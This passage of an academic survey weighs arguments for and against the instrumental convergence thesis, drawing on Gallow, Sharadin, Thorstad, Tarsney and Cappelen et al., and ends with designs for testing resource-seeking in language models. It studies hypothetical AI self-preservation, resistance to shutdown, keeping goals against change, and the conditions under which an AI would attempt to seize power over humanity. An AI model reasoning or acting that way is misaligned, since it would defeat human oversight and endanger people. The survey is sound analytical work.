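Turner gave up counting arguments partly because developers don't pick goals at random. On 14 June 2023, a month after Turner added his note, Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Divergence*. In it he grants for the sake of argument that an AI's goals are random, but argues that we still couldn't expect a rational agent with random goals to seek most of the things on Bostrom's list, which includes survival and resources.

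These results and the power-seeking theorems, which show that most reward functions favour keeping options open, are both valid. They seem to contradict each other because they are based on different assumptions about what a goal is about, and so count different things.

### An agent with random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who is ideally rational and whose desires are unknown. He starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, he reasons, we can't infer anything about Sia's desires from her intelligence, so we should treat them as randomly drawn unless somebody has designed them carefully.

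A "world" in his model is a complete way for things to turn out, including the whole of history. Sia's desires give each world a score. We don't know the scores, but we assume three things about them:

- No world has a higher expected score than any other.
- Each world's score is as likely to be a given amount above that shared average as the same amount below it.
- Learning how Sia scores some worlds tells us nothing about how she scores the others.

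A world includes everything that happens, so Sia's preferences about worlds can cover her own actions. She might want to calculate digits of pi and prefer not to interrupt the calculation to gather computers. Gallow calls such choices "grand world" decisions, and complains that earlier formal work, including the models by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and by Turner's team, left out such preferences.

### Why any two acts come out even

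Gallow's main result about single choices is that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia's desires are equally likely to favour either one. This is because every set of desires can be paired with its reverse, in which a world 3 points above the average is instead 3 points below it. Gallow's conditions make the reversed desires just as likely as the originals, and reversing the desires reverses any preference between the two acts.

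Suppose Sia has to choose between a taxi, which would deliver the courier's letter with probability 0.99, and a bus, which would deliver it with probability 0.95. We should expect her to prefer the taxi half the time, because for every Sia who wants the letter to arrive, there is an equally likely Sia who wants it not to arrive.

No available act can be the best for more than half of her possible desires, because it is better than any given alternative for only half of them. Gallow also proves that if there are $n$ acts, each has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of being the best, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

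Between those limits, he finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Assume that the scores are independent draws from one bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected utility of an act $A$ then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that $A$ leads to world $W$. An act with a certain outcome has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. An act that tosses a fair coin between two worlds has one of about $0.71\sigma$, because averaging two unrelated scores tends to pull the result towards the middle. If Sia has one act with a certain outcome and two of these coin tosses, the certain act is best with a probability of about 37%, and each coin toss with a probability of about 32%. The certain act is also the most likely to be the worst, again at 37%.

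So the bias is real but small, and it isn't obviously towards anything on Bostrom's list. Gallow suggests that Sia might leave more to chance by improving her own mind, because she can't know what her improved self will choose. A reader of Gallow's draft asked whether Sia would want to get rid of other agents to make the world more predictable. Gallow answered that people's response to the attempt would be hard to predict, and that a chance better than $1/n$ can still be very low.

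### First steps that belong to many plans

Things change when Sia makes several choices in a row. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make such choices. A "resolute" agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent works out what it will want to do later, takes that as given, and chooses its first step to fit.

Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one. She has five plans, one for each prize. In any pair of plans, each is equally likely to score higher, but only one of the five involves taking a prize on the first day. If the scores are independent draws from the same distribution, she waits on the first day with a probability of 4/5. The arithmetic is the same as at the fork, where two of the three endings lay to the right. Gallow therefore finds that both kinds of agent are biased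 towards choices that allow more choices later.

He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make her choose $a$. Three worlds are possible:

1. She keeps her desires and gets $a$.
2. She keeps her desires and gets $b$.
3. She changes her desires and gets $a$.

She will change her desires only if the third world has the highest score. If the scores are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability of that is 1/3, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Gallow says only that the probability of keeping them is above one half, because his three conditions allow some scores to vary more widely than others.

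That is a fairly large bias, but its size and direction depend on the options Sia has. If she would later choose among ten things instead of two, she keeps her desires with probability 10/11. But if she still has only $a$ and $b$ to choose between, and could adopt any of five new sets of desires, each leading to a different world, then five of the seven possible worlds involve a change. She therefore changes her desires with probability 5/7. One could object that Sia probably doesn't care which desires she has, so long as she gets what she now wants. In that case changing them could never be an improvement, but we would be assuming something about what she desires. Gallow accepts that not every decision will favour keeping one's desires, and he doesn't claim to know how common the decisions that do are.

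A bias towards more choices does not always favour staying alive, either. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Suppose that she can play at most nine rounds. She then has ten plans, from stopping after no rounds to stopping after nine. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% probability that she pulls the trigger at least once. (The riskier plans leave more to chance, which would reduce this figure somewhat.) The example is contrived, but it shows that the option that leaves more choices open can be the one that risks death, and that whether random desires favour more choices or survival depends on the decision.

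Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false. He thinks the biases he found at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

### How much depends on the sampling

The most useful objection came from another reader of Gallow's draft, who thought Gallow had compared the wrong things. Any two complete plans might be equally likely to be the best, yet nearly all the *best* plans might begin with the same step, such as improving one's technology. The reader imagined an agent that makes a million small changes to the world, and can first do something that makes every later change ten times as big.

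In a smaller version, Sia has ten steps and a dial that starts at 0. At each step she can turn it one notch left, turn it one notch right, or leave it alone. On the first step only, she can instead upgrade the dial so that each later turn moves it ten notches. How likely is she to upgrade?

| What Sia's desires are like | Chance that upgrading is strictly best |
|---|---|
| She scores every complete sequence of steps independently | 25% |
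| She cares only about the dial's final position, and scores each position independently | 43% |
| She cares only about the final position, and scores nearby positions similarly | 91% |

In the first row, each of the four possible first steps begins the same number of sequences, so each has a one in four chance and there is no bias. In the second row, Sia has 19 possible final positions if she upgrades and 21 if she doesn't, with three in common, so upgrading is slightly less likely to be the better choice. In the third row, Sia is equally likely to want to finish close to a favourite position or far from a hated one, and that position could be any whole number from −90 to 90. Upgrading is then better in 331 of 362 cases, because it lets her reach distant parts of the dial.

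Gallow's theorem about pairs holds in all three rows. For any two plans that end in different positions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. The reversal argument requires only that each set of desires be as likely as its reverse, not that the scores be independent. So the theorem is compatible with a very strong bias towards gaining capability, and also with none. Conclusions about the bias depend instead on the independence assumption, which several readers of the draft objected to because they expected an agent to value similar worlds similarly.

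Gallow replied that he wasn't confident about what would happen in the first critic's technology example. If a first step opens up more plans, he said, that counts in its favour, but if those plans are less predictable, that counts against it. The critic then specified that the upgrade should neither open up more plans nor make them less predictable, as in the first row of the table. Gallow told another reader that he had chosen the most natural way of spreading probabilities he could think of, and that anyone who disliked it should propose a better one.

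That is a fair challenge, but independence looks like a poor way to represent goals. In the first row, Sia might be delighted to see the dial at 40 but appalled to see it at 41, or appalled to see it at 40 if she had paused at the fourth step instead of the fifth. Hardly any goal that someone could put into words works this way, and even odd goals such as counting grains of sand do not. The orthogonality thesis doesn't require independence either, since it holds that any goal is *possible*, which doesn't settle how probable each one is.

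Gallow finds it plausible that some of the things on Bostrom's list would be useful to have, but his independence assumption counts against this. If Sia scores every sequence independently, even a dial that someone has already upgraded for her is no more useful than the original, since it offers the same number of sequences. On his measure, a resource helps only if it gives her more possible futures or makes their outcomes more certain. So his model challenges the claim that such things are useful as well as the claim that they are worth acquiring, though only for people who accept his way of sampling desires.

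The assumption that "nearby positions have similar scores" is not neutral, and for anything more complicated than a dial, it isn't obvious which outcomes are near one another. One reader of the draft thought that every such measure was arbitrary except the one that actual training produces. That may well be right, but the thesis was supposed to work without any knowledge of how the agent came about. Thorstad draws a similar lesson from Gallow under the heading "Nothing from nothing", which is that the argument for power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about artificial agents, perhaps including technical ones about how developers build them.

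A more recent reply, *The Veto Variable* (2026), treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal. It tries to derive the direction of this effect from premises about persistence, without a measure over goals. If that works, Gallow's sampling is irrelevant here, as it was for Russell's robot. But we still need a measure to say how many agents are in the robot's position, and *The Veto Variable* cites the convergence literature as evidence that such agents are typical. It also concedes that the size of the effect is an open question.

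*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects an assumption Gallow shares with Bostrom, that one fixed utility function determines everything an agent does. It argues that evolved creatures don't have such a function, that an intelligence flexible enough to cope with the real world couldn't be run by one, and that the many values implicit in the texts a language model is trained on don't reduce to one either. If so, an AI might be less single-minded than Sia, which would affect what it pursues and how far. This matters less for whether power and resources are useful, because money can help someone with a dozen competing values as well as someone with one.

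### More likely than what?

Bostrom's thesis is that certain things would "increase the chances" of an agent achieving its goal. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence*, asks what the increase is measured against. Philosophers generally accept that you have an instrumental reason to do something if it promotes one of your goals. Bostrom's alarming conclusion requires that acting to acquire extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal, so we need to know what "promote" means.

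On most accounts, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline, but the accounts differ on what the baseline is. The courier's detour for taxi money shows how much this matters. Going for the cash gives a 0.90 chance of delivering the letter on time, taking the bus gives 0.95, and a third option, walking, gives 0.30. Suppose this courier is 80% likely to take the bus and will otherwise go for the cash.

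| Account of promotion | Baseline | Does going for the cash promote delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than if the agent did nothing | 0 | Yes |
| More likely than if the agent didn't do this | 0.95 | No |
| More likely than just before the act | 0.94 | No |
| More likely than if the agent walked instead | 0.30 | Yes |
| More likely than if the agent took the bus instead | 0.95 | No |

The second and third answers depend on the courier's habits. If the courier were 80% likely to walk and would otherwise go for the cash, those two baselines would be 0.30 and 0.42, and both answers would become "yes", even though the routes would be the same.

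Sharadin thinks this sort of result counts against the first three accounts. One of his examples is Artie, an academic who wants a permanent post. Artie's chance of getting it is 0.95 if he publishes regularly, 0.75 if he publishes sporadically and 0.001 if he doesn't publish. Because he is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, his chance beforehand is about 0.91. Against that baseline, publishing sporadically works against his goal, which seems absurd when it is so much better than not publishing. With the do-nothing baseline, an action promotes a goal only if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would, so doing nothing can't count as promoting your goal even when it is the only way to achieve it.

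Sharadin prefers the account in the last two rows, on which an act promotes a goal only *rather than* some particular alternative. Bostrom's premise is then incomplete until we name the alternative, and Sharadin argues that no alternative gives Bostrom what he needs. He grants that acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but says this is dangerous only if agents often have to choose between the two. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but there are many goals that doing so wouldn't promote. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop can buy it with a dollar as well as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class would be worse off with the million.

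He illustrates the first half of this with a man called Brett. Cooking and eating people would serve almost any goal Brett has better than eating poison would. But this is a reason to avoid Brett only if you expect him to run out of other food.

The argument is strong against anyone who moves from "more than none" to "as much as possible" without noticing. But the examples of gum and the middle class show only that *some* goals don't need extreme resources, and Bostrom's claim is about a wide range of goals, not all of them. Sharadin recognizes this and considers open-ended goals, such as calculating ever more digits of pi, but replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. He cites Gallow for the claim that random sampling doesn't give this result, so this part of his case also depends on how one samples.

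His other reply doesn't need a measure. It applies Gallow's point about billionaires to amounts of resources. Even if an agent could always use more resources, *pursuing* an extreme amount is harder than pursuing a moderate amount and can fail in worse ways. Pursuing the extreme amount could still be better for an agent that finds resources easy to acquire. The reply also suggests that he conceded too much earlier, since acquiring some resources rather than none can also be a mistake, as it is for the courier.

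Sharadin also considers an account that doesn't use probabilities, on which an act promotes a goal if it makes the world a better match for what the goal describes. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting each grain promotes it. On this account, resources promote a goal only if they are part of what the agent wants, so the courier's cash doesn't promote delivery, and neither would ten million dollars. This gets rid of convergence, but perhaps too easily, because the account also seems to imply that buying a train ticket does nothing to promote the goal of being in Paris. He notes that defenders of the account usually combine it with a probabilistic one, which raises the question about baselines again.

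None of this refutes the usefulness claim, which doesn't mention *extreme* amounts. Suppose a dollar helps with most goals and the next million helps with few. The claim is then true of the dollar, and whether it is true of the million depends on the environment and the measure.

### Does having a goal mean wanting to keep it?

Gallow thought that keeping one's desires was the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has.

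A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. Suppose she paints all day and doesn't press it. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never irrational, because she works towards her goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knowingly does something that will prevent it.

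The critic's answer is more natural for an agent that, like Sia, judges the future by what it wants now. But an agent could also treat a future failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal by then. Another participant objected that an agent that scored each moment by the values it held at that moment would want to switch to goals that are very easy to satisfy. Southan answered that he wasn't assuming such an agent or predicting that AIs will change their goals. He claimed only that it wouldn't be instrumentally irrational if they did.

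There is a similar dispute about people. On one view, you can comply with instrumental rationality either by taking the necessary means or by dropping the end, much as Kant's principle lets someone give up on the house on the hill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes the objection that the different ways of complying don't seem equally rational. For instance, abandoning your belief that the means are necessary seems worse than abandoning the end.

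Whether the thesis is trivial doesn't depend on who is right about Marian. We can describe both kinds of agent without contradiction, and both have goals in the ordinary sense, so it doesn't follow from the meaning of "goal" that an agent will try to keep the ones it has. Nobody in the dispute denies the usefulness claim as applied to goals, which is that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely. The disagreement is about whether a rational agent has to act on that, which is a question about the pursuit claim.

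## Whether the thesis predicts what an agent will choose

Someone can accept that money, survival and information help with most goals and still be unable to predict what a particular agent will do. A claim can be true of every agent without helping an observer predict their actions. For example, "Every traveller prefers the route that best suits her trip" is true of all travellers, but it doesn't help a railway decide how many trains to run. "Most people who enter this station at eight in the morning take the train to the city" is much more useful for that, even though it can have many exceptions.

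Thorstad's criticisms suggest that the weak thesis is like the claim about routes. Tarsney gives the best answer, though he concedes a good deal.

### What the theorems prove and what the argument needs

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) accepts the proofs of the best-known formal results and asks how much each one supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, his version of the strong thesis.

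Thorstad finds Benson-Tilsen and Soares's results about an indifferent agent plausible but unsurprising, since people often destroy things they care little about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans. The case for catastrophe has to cover agents that do care about people. The third theorem covers such agents, but only where the gain elsewhere outweighs the loss to the region. People and governments routinely make trades like that, often rightly. The argument still lacks the premise that a superintelligent agent would probably encounter a trade large enough to disempower humanity permanently, and would think it worth making.

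Thorstad also points out that the agent's concern for each region is an input to the model. In the Bit Universe, where the agent burns some cells to set others to 1, suppose that a 1 in the human region is worth 3 and a 1 anywhere else is worth 1. Burning a 1 elsewhere to create a 1 in the human region loses the agent 1 and gains it 3, so it moves resources *towards* people. Thorstad expects designers to choose weights like these. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent that cares a lot about a region will rearrange it to suit itself, and that people may hate the result because human preferences are complicated. This worry is serious, but it is about how hard it is to describe what people want, and Thorstad is right that the theorems don't support it.

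Thorstad thinks simple fixes might remove some of the dangers in the model. For example, the agent could estimate the probability $q$ that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by $q$ or $q^2$. Suppose a drastic act is worth 100 with $q = 0.1$, and a modest one is worth 20 with $q = 0.95$. Multiplying by $q$ gives 10 and 19, so the agent chooses the modest act. But if the drastic act were worth 10,000, the agent would choose it even with $q^2$, which gives 100 and about 18. His other suggestion, that the agent ignore every act whose $q$ is below some threshold, would rule out those acts however high their utility. Either fix would fail if the agent estimated $q$ badly, or could raise it by manipulating the people judging.

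The theorems by Turner's team concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. If a machine already has a disastrous aim, its resistance to shutdown explains why people can't just switch it off, but doesn't show that it would have such an aim in the first place. Thorstad considers two ways of getting from the theorems to the team's conjecture about accumulating resources at others' expense. The first is that agents would take resources to protect their options. Following Gallow, he replies that disempowering people can also remove options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. The second is that an agent with a lot of power in the theorems' sense is already a threat. He replies that an agent might want that kind of power for a benign purpose, such as saving the whales.

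He finds similar gaps in the later results. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is also about avoiding shutdown, and Turner and Tadepalli's prediction about advanced training goes well beyond what they proved.

### Dreamland and the old lady

One of Thorstad's objections replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave, and each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If there are 98 places to settle in Dreamland and two outside, and the reward for each is drawn independently from the same distribution, a patient agent will enter Dreamland for 98% of reward functions.

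Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then they would also have to accept that there is an easy way to make dangerous machines harmless. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but it means that counting states can't show that agents avoid shutdown either.

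The second answer seems better. It lets us count outcomes that agents are likely to value differently, though the original count still fails. If most goals that developers might give a machine concern things outside it, such as parcels, patients or proofs, then Dreamland is one outcome among many for those goals. The prediction that the machine will stay out of Dreamland then depends on what developers want from machines, which we can find out.

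Another objection is that a fact about most permutations of an agent's values doesn't predict what that agent will choose. Suppose that Thorstad can help an old lady cross the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, 18 favour a crime, but it would be absurd to conclude that the old lady has a 75% chance of coming to harm. Thorstad acts on the values he has, and he could not easily have had most of the others. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of permutations that favour crime without making him any more dangerous.

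He calls such facts "motivationally inert". They would be informative if an agent could easily have had a permutation of its actual values, which depends on how it acquired them. His own upbringing explains why he isn't a typical permutation. An AI's training might explain the same about the AI, and he thinks even imperfect training could teach a superintelligent system that disempowering humanity is wrong. But this too is a claim about training, and the example of the old lady doesn't establish it for machines. The example does show that anyone who uses the count has to give a reason to think the agent could easily have had the permuted values.

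### How much misalignment is enough

Many people who worry about power-seeking don't rely on theorems. They argue that developers will deploy misaligned agents (agents with goals people would not want them to have) and that such agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody should expect it to seize power.

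The argument depends on something much worse, and he describes two possibilities. An agent might care far too little about whether people lose control of their future. Or it might care somewhat, but value another goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss. For example, if an agent counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 and each cup of green tea as a gain of 0.001, a million cups make up for the loss. If the value of tea levels off at 10 in total, no amount of tea is enough. So a goal that is slightly wrong in content can be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether its value has a ceiling.

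Thorstad doubts that language models will be misaligned to this degree. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Then he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, an example from Russell. The model refused and said that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. This is decent evidence that a model can interpret a badly worded goal sensibly, which many older thought experiments assumed a machine would not do. It is weaker evidence about how a model would act, since a model gives up nothing by answering a question about tumours.

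Thorstad also complains that the formal models treat machines as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to appreciate the reasons against it. A defender can reply that an agent might understand those reasons and not care about them. He recognises this possibility but says it needs an argument. That seems fair, but both sides need one, because an AI model's skill at moral judgement doesn't show that it will act on its judgements.

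### Tarsney's random agent

As Tarsney observes, Thorstad and Gallow mostly show that the case for convergent power-seeking lacks support, which leaves open whether someone could supply that support. He tries to, assuming as little as possible about goals and environments.

In Tarsney's framework, an agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy for all of the agent's choices produces a lottery, which gives each outcome a probability. Each position in the tree has a set of lotteries that the agent could bring about from there. His basic idea is that an agent has more power when this set is larger.

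The agent maximises expected utility, and its goals are random under the three conditions described earlier. A ranking of positions is *strictly* convergent if the agent, when choosing between two positions with one ranked above the other, is more likely to take the higher one. It is *absolutely* convergent if the agent takes the higher one with probability 1.

Tarsney defines "larger" in four ways:

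| When one position gives more power than another | What he proves about a random agent |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: it offers every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | More likely to choose it |
| Interiority: it extends the other's set of lotteries in every direction | Certain to choose it |
| Permuted inclusion: the same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose it |
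| Permuted interiority: the same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | More likely to choose it |

Relabelling lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes. If one door leads to a choice of three islands and another to a choice of five mountains, neither set of options contains the other. But if we swap the names of the islands with those of three of the mountains, the first set becomes part of the second, with two mountains left over.

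The third row of the table is weaker than one might expect. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down gives the agent a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). After we swap the names of outcomes 1 and 2 in the lottery for going up, going down offers everything that going up offers, plus an extra lottery. But outcome 3 has the same probability throughout, so the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down otherwise. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

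### Money, legal authority, or both

Suppose an agent in a city can take option X, which gives it more money, or option Y, which gives it more legal authority. We don't know which of the three goals below it has. The figures are its chances of success.

| Goal | X: more money | Y: more authority | Z: at least as much of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a collection of rare maps | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
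| Close a street to cars | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Build a tram line | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

If the city offers only X and Y, expecting agents to seek power doesn't help us predict which one an agent will choose. Money and authority are both kinds of power, and the map collector would choose X while the opponent of cars would choose Y. We could rank the options by deciding how many dollars a unit of authority is worth, but that rate depends on the agent's goal. If we learned that 80% of agents in this city collect maps, we could predict X with some confidence, but we would be relying on what we knew about their goals.

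The city adds option Z, which gives at least as much money as X and at least as much authority as Y, at no extra cost. Neither X nor Y is better than Z in any row, so the agent loses nothing by choosing Z, whichever goal it has. If the three goals are equally likely and the agent tosses a coin when options tie, it chooses Z with probability 2/3, and X and Y with probability 1/6 each. If authority also helps a little with buying maps, and money with closing streets, so that Z gives 0.91 and 0.81 in the first two rows, the agent is certain to choose Z. These two versions correspond roughly to inclusion and interiority.

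The prediction follows from the dominance claim and the premise that the agent picks its best option. So an analytic claim can still help an observer predict what the agent will do. But the prediction applies only if the city offers something like Z, and no proof can guarantee that it does. Tarsney admits that real agents will rarely if ever face options that can be ranked by inclusion or interiority, because most choices open some possibilities and close others.

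Survival is one of his better candidates for a Z. A dead agent can do nothing, so its death leads to a single lottery. He supposes, with some idealisation, that a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and could get others by acting. There are exceptions, such as a hunger striker whose death would start a revolt that he couldn't start by staying alive and doing nothing.

Tarsney also uses interiority to answer the charge of triviality. He shows that an agent with any preferences will accept *some* risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is better in this sense. In the city, suppose that trying to get Z carries a probability $p$ of ending up with nothing and failing altogether. With the improved figures, the map collector compares $0.91(1-p)$ with 0.90, and tries for Z only if $p$ is below about 1.1%. The tram builder compares $0.70(1-p)$ with 0.40, and tries if $p$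 is below about 43%. Both are certain to choose Z when they can get it without risk, but the tram builder would accept a much larger risk for it. The theorem guarantees that the tolerable risk is above zero, while the strong thesis depends on how large it is.

An agent might also dislike having or seeking authority. Tarsney accepts that no goal is absolutely convergent if agents can have strong enough feelings about their own actions. But he argues that if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still choose power more often than not. This reply depends on our ignorance. If developers had trained the agent to avoid authority, we would have a reason to expect the aversion.

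### Why there is no general ranking

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all positions, including X and Y, in a way that works for every measure over goals that meets his conditions. His proof compares the power to prevent an outcome with the power to promote one.

Suppose a foreign ministry will post a diplomat to one of four cities. With a veto, she can rule out one city, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. With a patron, she can raise the probability of one city to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

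If she would be equally happy in three of the cities and miserable in the fourth, the veto guarantees her a good posting, while the patron gives her a 5/6 chance of one. If she would be happy in only one city and equally miserable in the others, her chance of a good posting is 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the patron. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "easy to please" and the second "hard to please". His conditions for a random agent don't settle which kind is more common, because they treat the cities alike and don't restrict how many of them the agent is likely to enjoy.

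The veto is better for the diplomat if her two middle-ranked cities are together worth more to her than her best and worst cities together. If her four scores are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens exactly half the time. If nearly all diplomats are easy to please, we should expect them to choose the veto. So we could predict their choices well if we knew something about how diplomats come to have their tastes, even without knowing which cities they like.

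Tarsney concludes that any notion of power based only on conceptual analysis will either leave some pairs of positions unranked or fail to predict choices between them. The POWER measure used by Turner's team ranks every pair, but only after someone specifies a distribution of reward functions, which is information about goals. Turner had described a related difficulty in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he admitted that one link he had shown between power and convergence was "a bit tautological", because both implicitly depended on the same variable.

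An observer may also need to know how the agent makes decisions. Tarsney says his assumption of expected utility maximisation is substantive, and he is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must satisfy it. The forum post *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* similarly argues that whether an AI converges on instrumental goals depends on its internal processes. One commenter on the post remarked that nobody worries about rocks seizing power because rocks have no purposes that power would serve.

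### Near-absolute power

Prediction is easier when an agent could gain almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could choose any lottery available from another position, including the postings available to the diplomat with the veto or the patron. So no agent would do better in another position, and most would do worse. He adds that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility.

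This is a statement about *having* such power. Whether an agent would try to get it depends on more. Give the agent's best outcome a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0, and suppose that near-absolute power would let it bring about the best outcome with a probability of 0.99. Let $v$ be what it expects if it doesn't try, $s$ its chance of success if it does, and assume that failure leads to its worst outcome. Then it should try if

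$$0.99\,s > v.$$

If the agent already expects 0.6, it needs a chance of success above about 61%, rising to about 96% if it expects 0.95. Tarsney similarly says that most agents would find absolute power tempting unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had very serious downsides. He contrasts this with a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out "a quiet, carefree, private life". He thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence about what AI agents will do in that world.

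The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have written about how humanity might survive AI. One critic of that work, Rory Svarc, argued that agents can want power without wanting it enough to destroy anyone, and that countries are generally like this. Cappelen and colleagues were sympathetic and said, citing Gallow and Tarsney, that the exact force of convergence arguments was still under investigation. But they replied that countries deter one another because they have comparable power, and that people may be unable to deter a much more powerful machine, which would mean a high $s$ in the inequality.

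They also suggest strengthening the argument by assuming more about the environment. People might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better models, take the product of their labour and frustrate most of their goals, which would make $v$ low. If an agent expects only 0.1 from carrying on as it is, a chance of success of just over 10% is enough. The argument would then be less general, since it would no longer rest on what is useful to agents everywhere, but we could check its prediction against how people treat AI systems. People would also have some control over the result, because they could improve the systems' prospects as well as their own defences.

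Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying the probability that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, the probability that people treat it very badly, and the probability of a catastrophe if both happen. With made-up values of 50%, 40% and 20%, the result is 4%. A small number is enough for their argument, because convergence is one of several considerations and only has to lower the probability that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. Thorstad's objection is much more damaging to an argument that treats catastrophe as the default outcome.

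Even a prediction that an agent will seek near-absolute power doesn't imply that anyone else will lose theirs. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers. Each would go along with any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He finds it plausible that when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one agent's power comes at least partly at the others' expense, but he leaves open when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal.

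Tarsney says that a 50% chance of power-seeking by the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He is surely right, but his theorems don't establish that probability. Strict convergence gives a probability above one half only when an agent chooses between two positions that his definitions rank, and they may not rank an uncertain bid for control over humanity. He says the most interesting thing to calculate would be how likely such an agent is to make the attempt when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. Calculating this would require a well-founded distribution over the goals the agent might have and an estimate of what it stands to lose by trying.

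## Tests on AI systems and what would count against the thesis, 2022 to 2026

Tarsney's theorems don't show how often real agents try to gain power. To find out, researchers have tested language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents. Their results are hard to interpret unless we decide beforehand what would count against each reading of the thesis. An experiment supports a claim only if some possible outcome would have counted against it.

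| Reading | What would disconfirm it | How to measure that |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance claim | No observation could. An apparent exception shows only that a condition of the proof failed, for example because other people reacted | Check the proof, then check whether its conditions hold in the case at hand |
| Usefulness claim | In the environment in question, an agent can achieve most goals just as well without the extra resource | Give an able agent many different goals, hand it the resource for free in half of the trials, and compare its success |
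| Worth-the-cost claim | For most goals, agents that go and get the resource do worse than agents that take the best alternative | Assign agents to each plan and compare their success, counting time, risk and penalties |
| Pursuit claim | Agents of the kind in question seldom try to get the resource, even when they know it would help | Leave the choice to the agents and record how often they try |

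Suppose the courier's town introduces free trams that let the courier finish every errand on time. Taxi money would then not improve the courier's chances on any of the hundred errands, so the usefulness claim would be false in that town.

To assess the worth-the-cost claim, we have to compare complete plans, including their costs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this comparison depends on a model of the environment, and that an action judged useful in an inaccurate model may make things worse. So seeing agents pursue a resource doesn't show that pursuing it is worth the cost.

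Experiments on AI models mostly address the pursuit claim, because they record what a model chooses. A few also report how often models succeed without the extra resource, which is evidence about how useful the resource is.

### Separating usefulness from other causes

An AI model might acquire a resource for reasons unrelated to the resource's usefulness. Gerson and Aditya point out in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* that many motives can plausibly lead to the same action. To find out whether a model wants a resource as a means, an experimenter has to independently vary the model's final goal and whether the resource helps achieve it.

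For example, suppose that an office assistant can draw extra computing credits. In some trials it has to translate a manual, in others it has to plan a delivery route, and in others it has to sort an archive of photographs. Each job comes in two versions. In one, the assistant's own credits run out before the job is done, and in the other they are ample. Everything else stays the same, including whether the assistant has permission to draw more. For each goal $g$, we can then calculate

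$$D(g) = P(\text{draws credits} \mid g, \text{useful}) - P(\text{draws credits} \mid g, \text{useless}).$$

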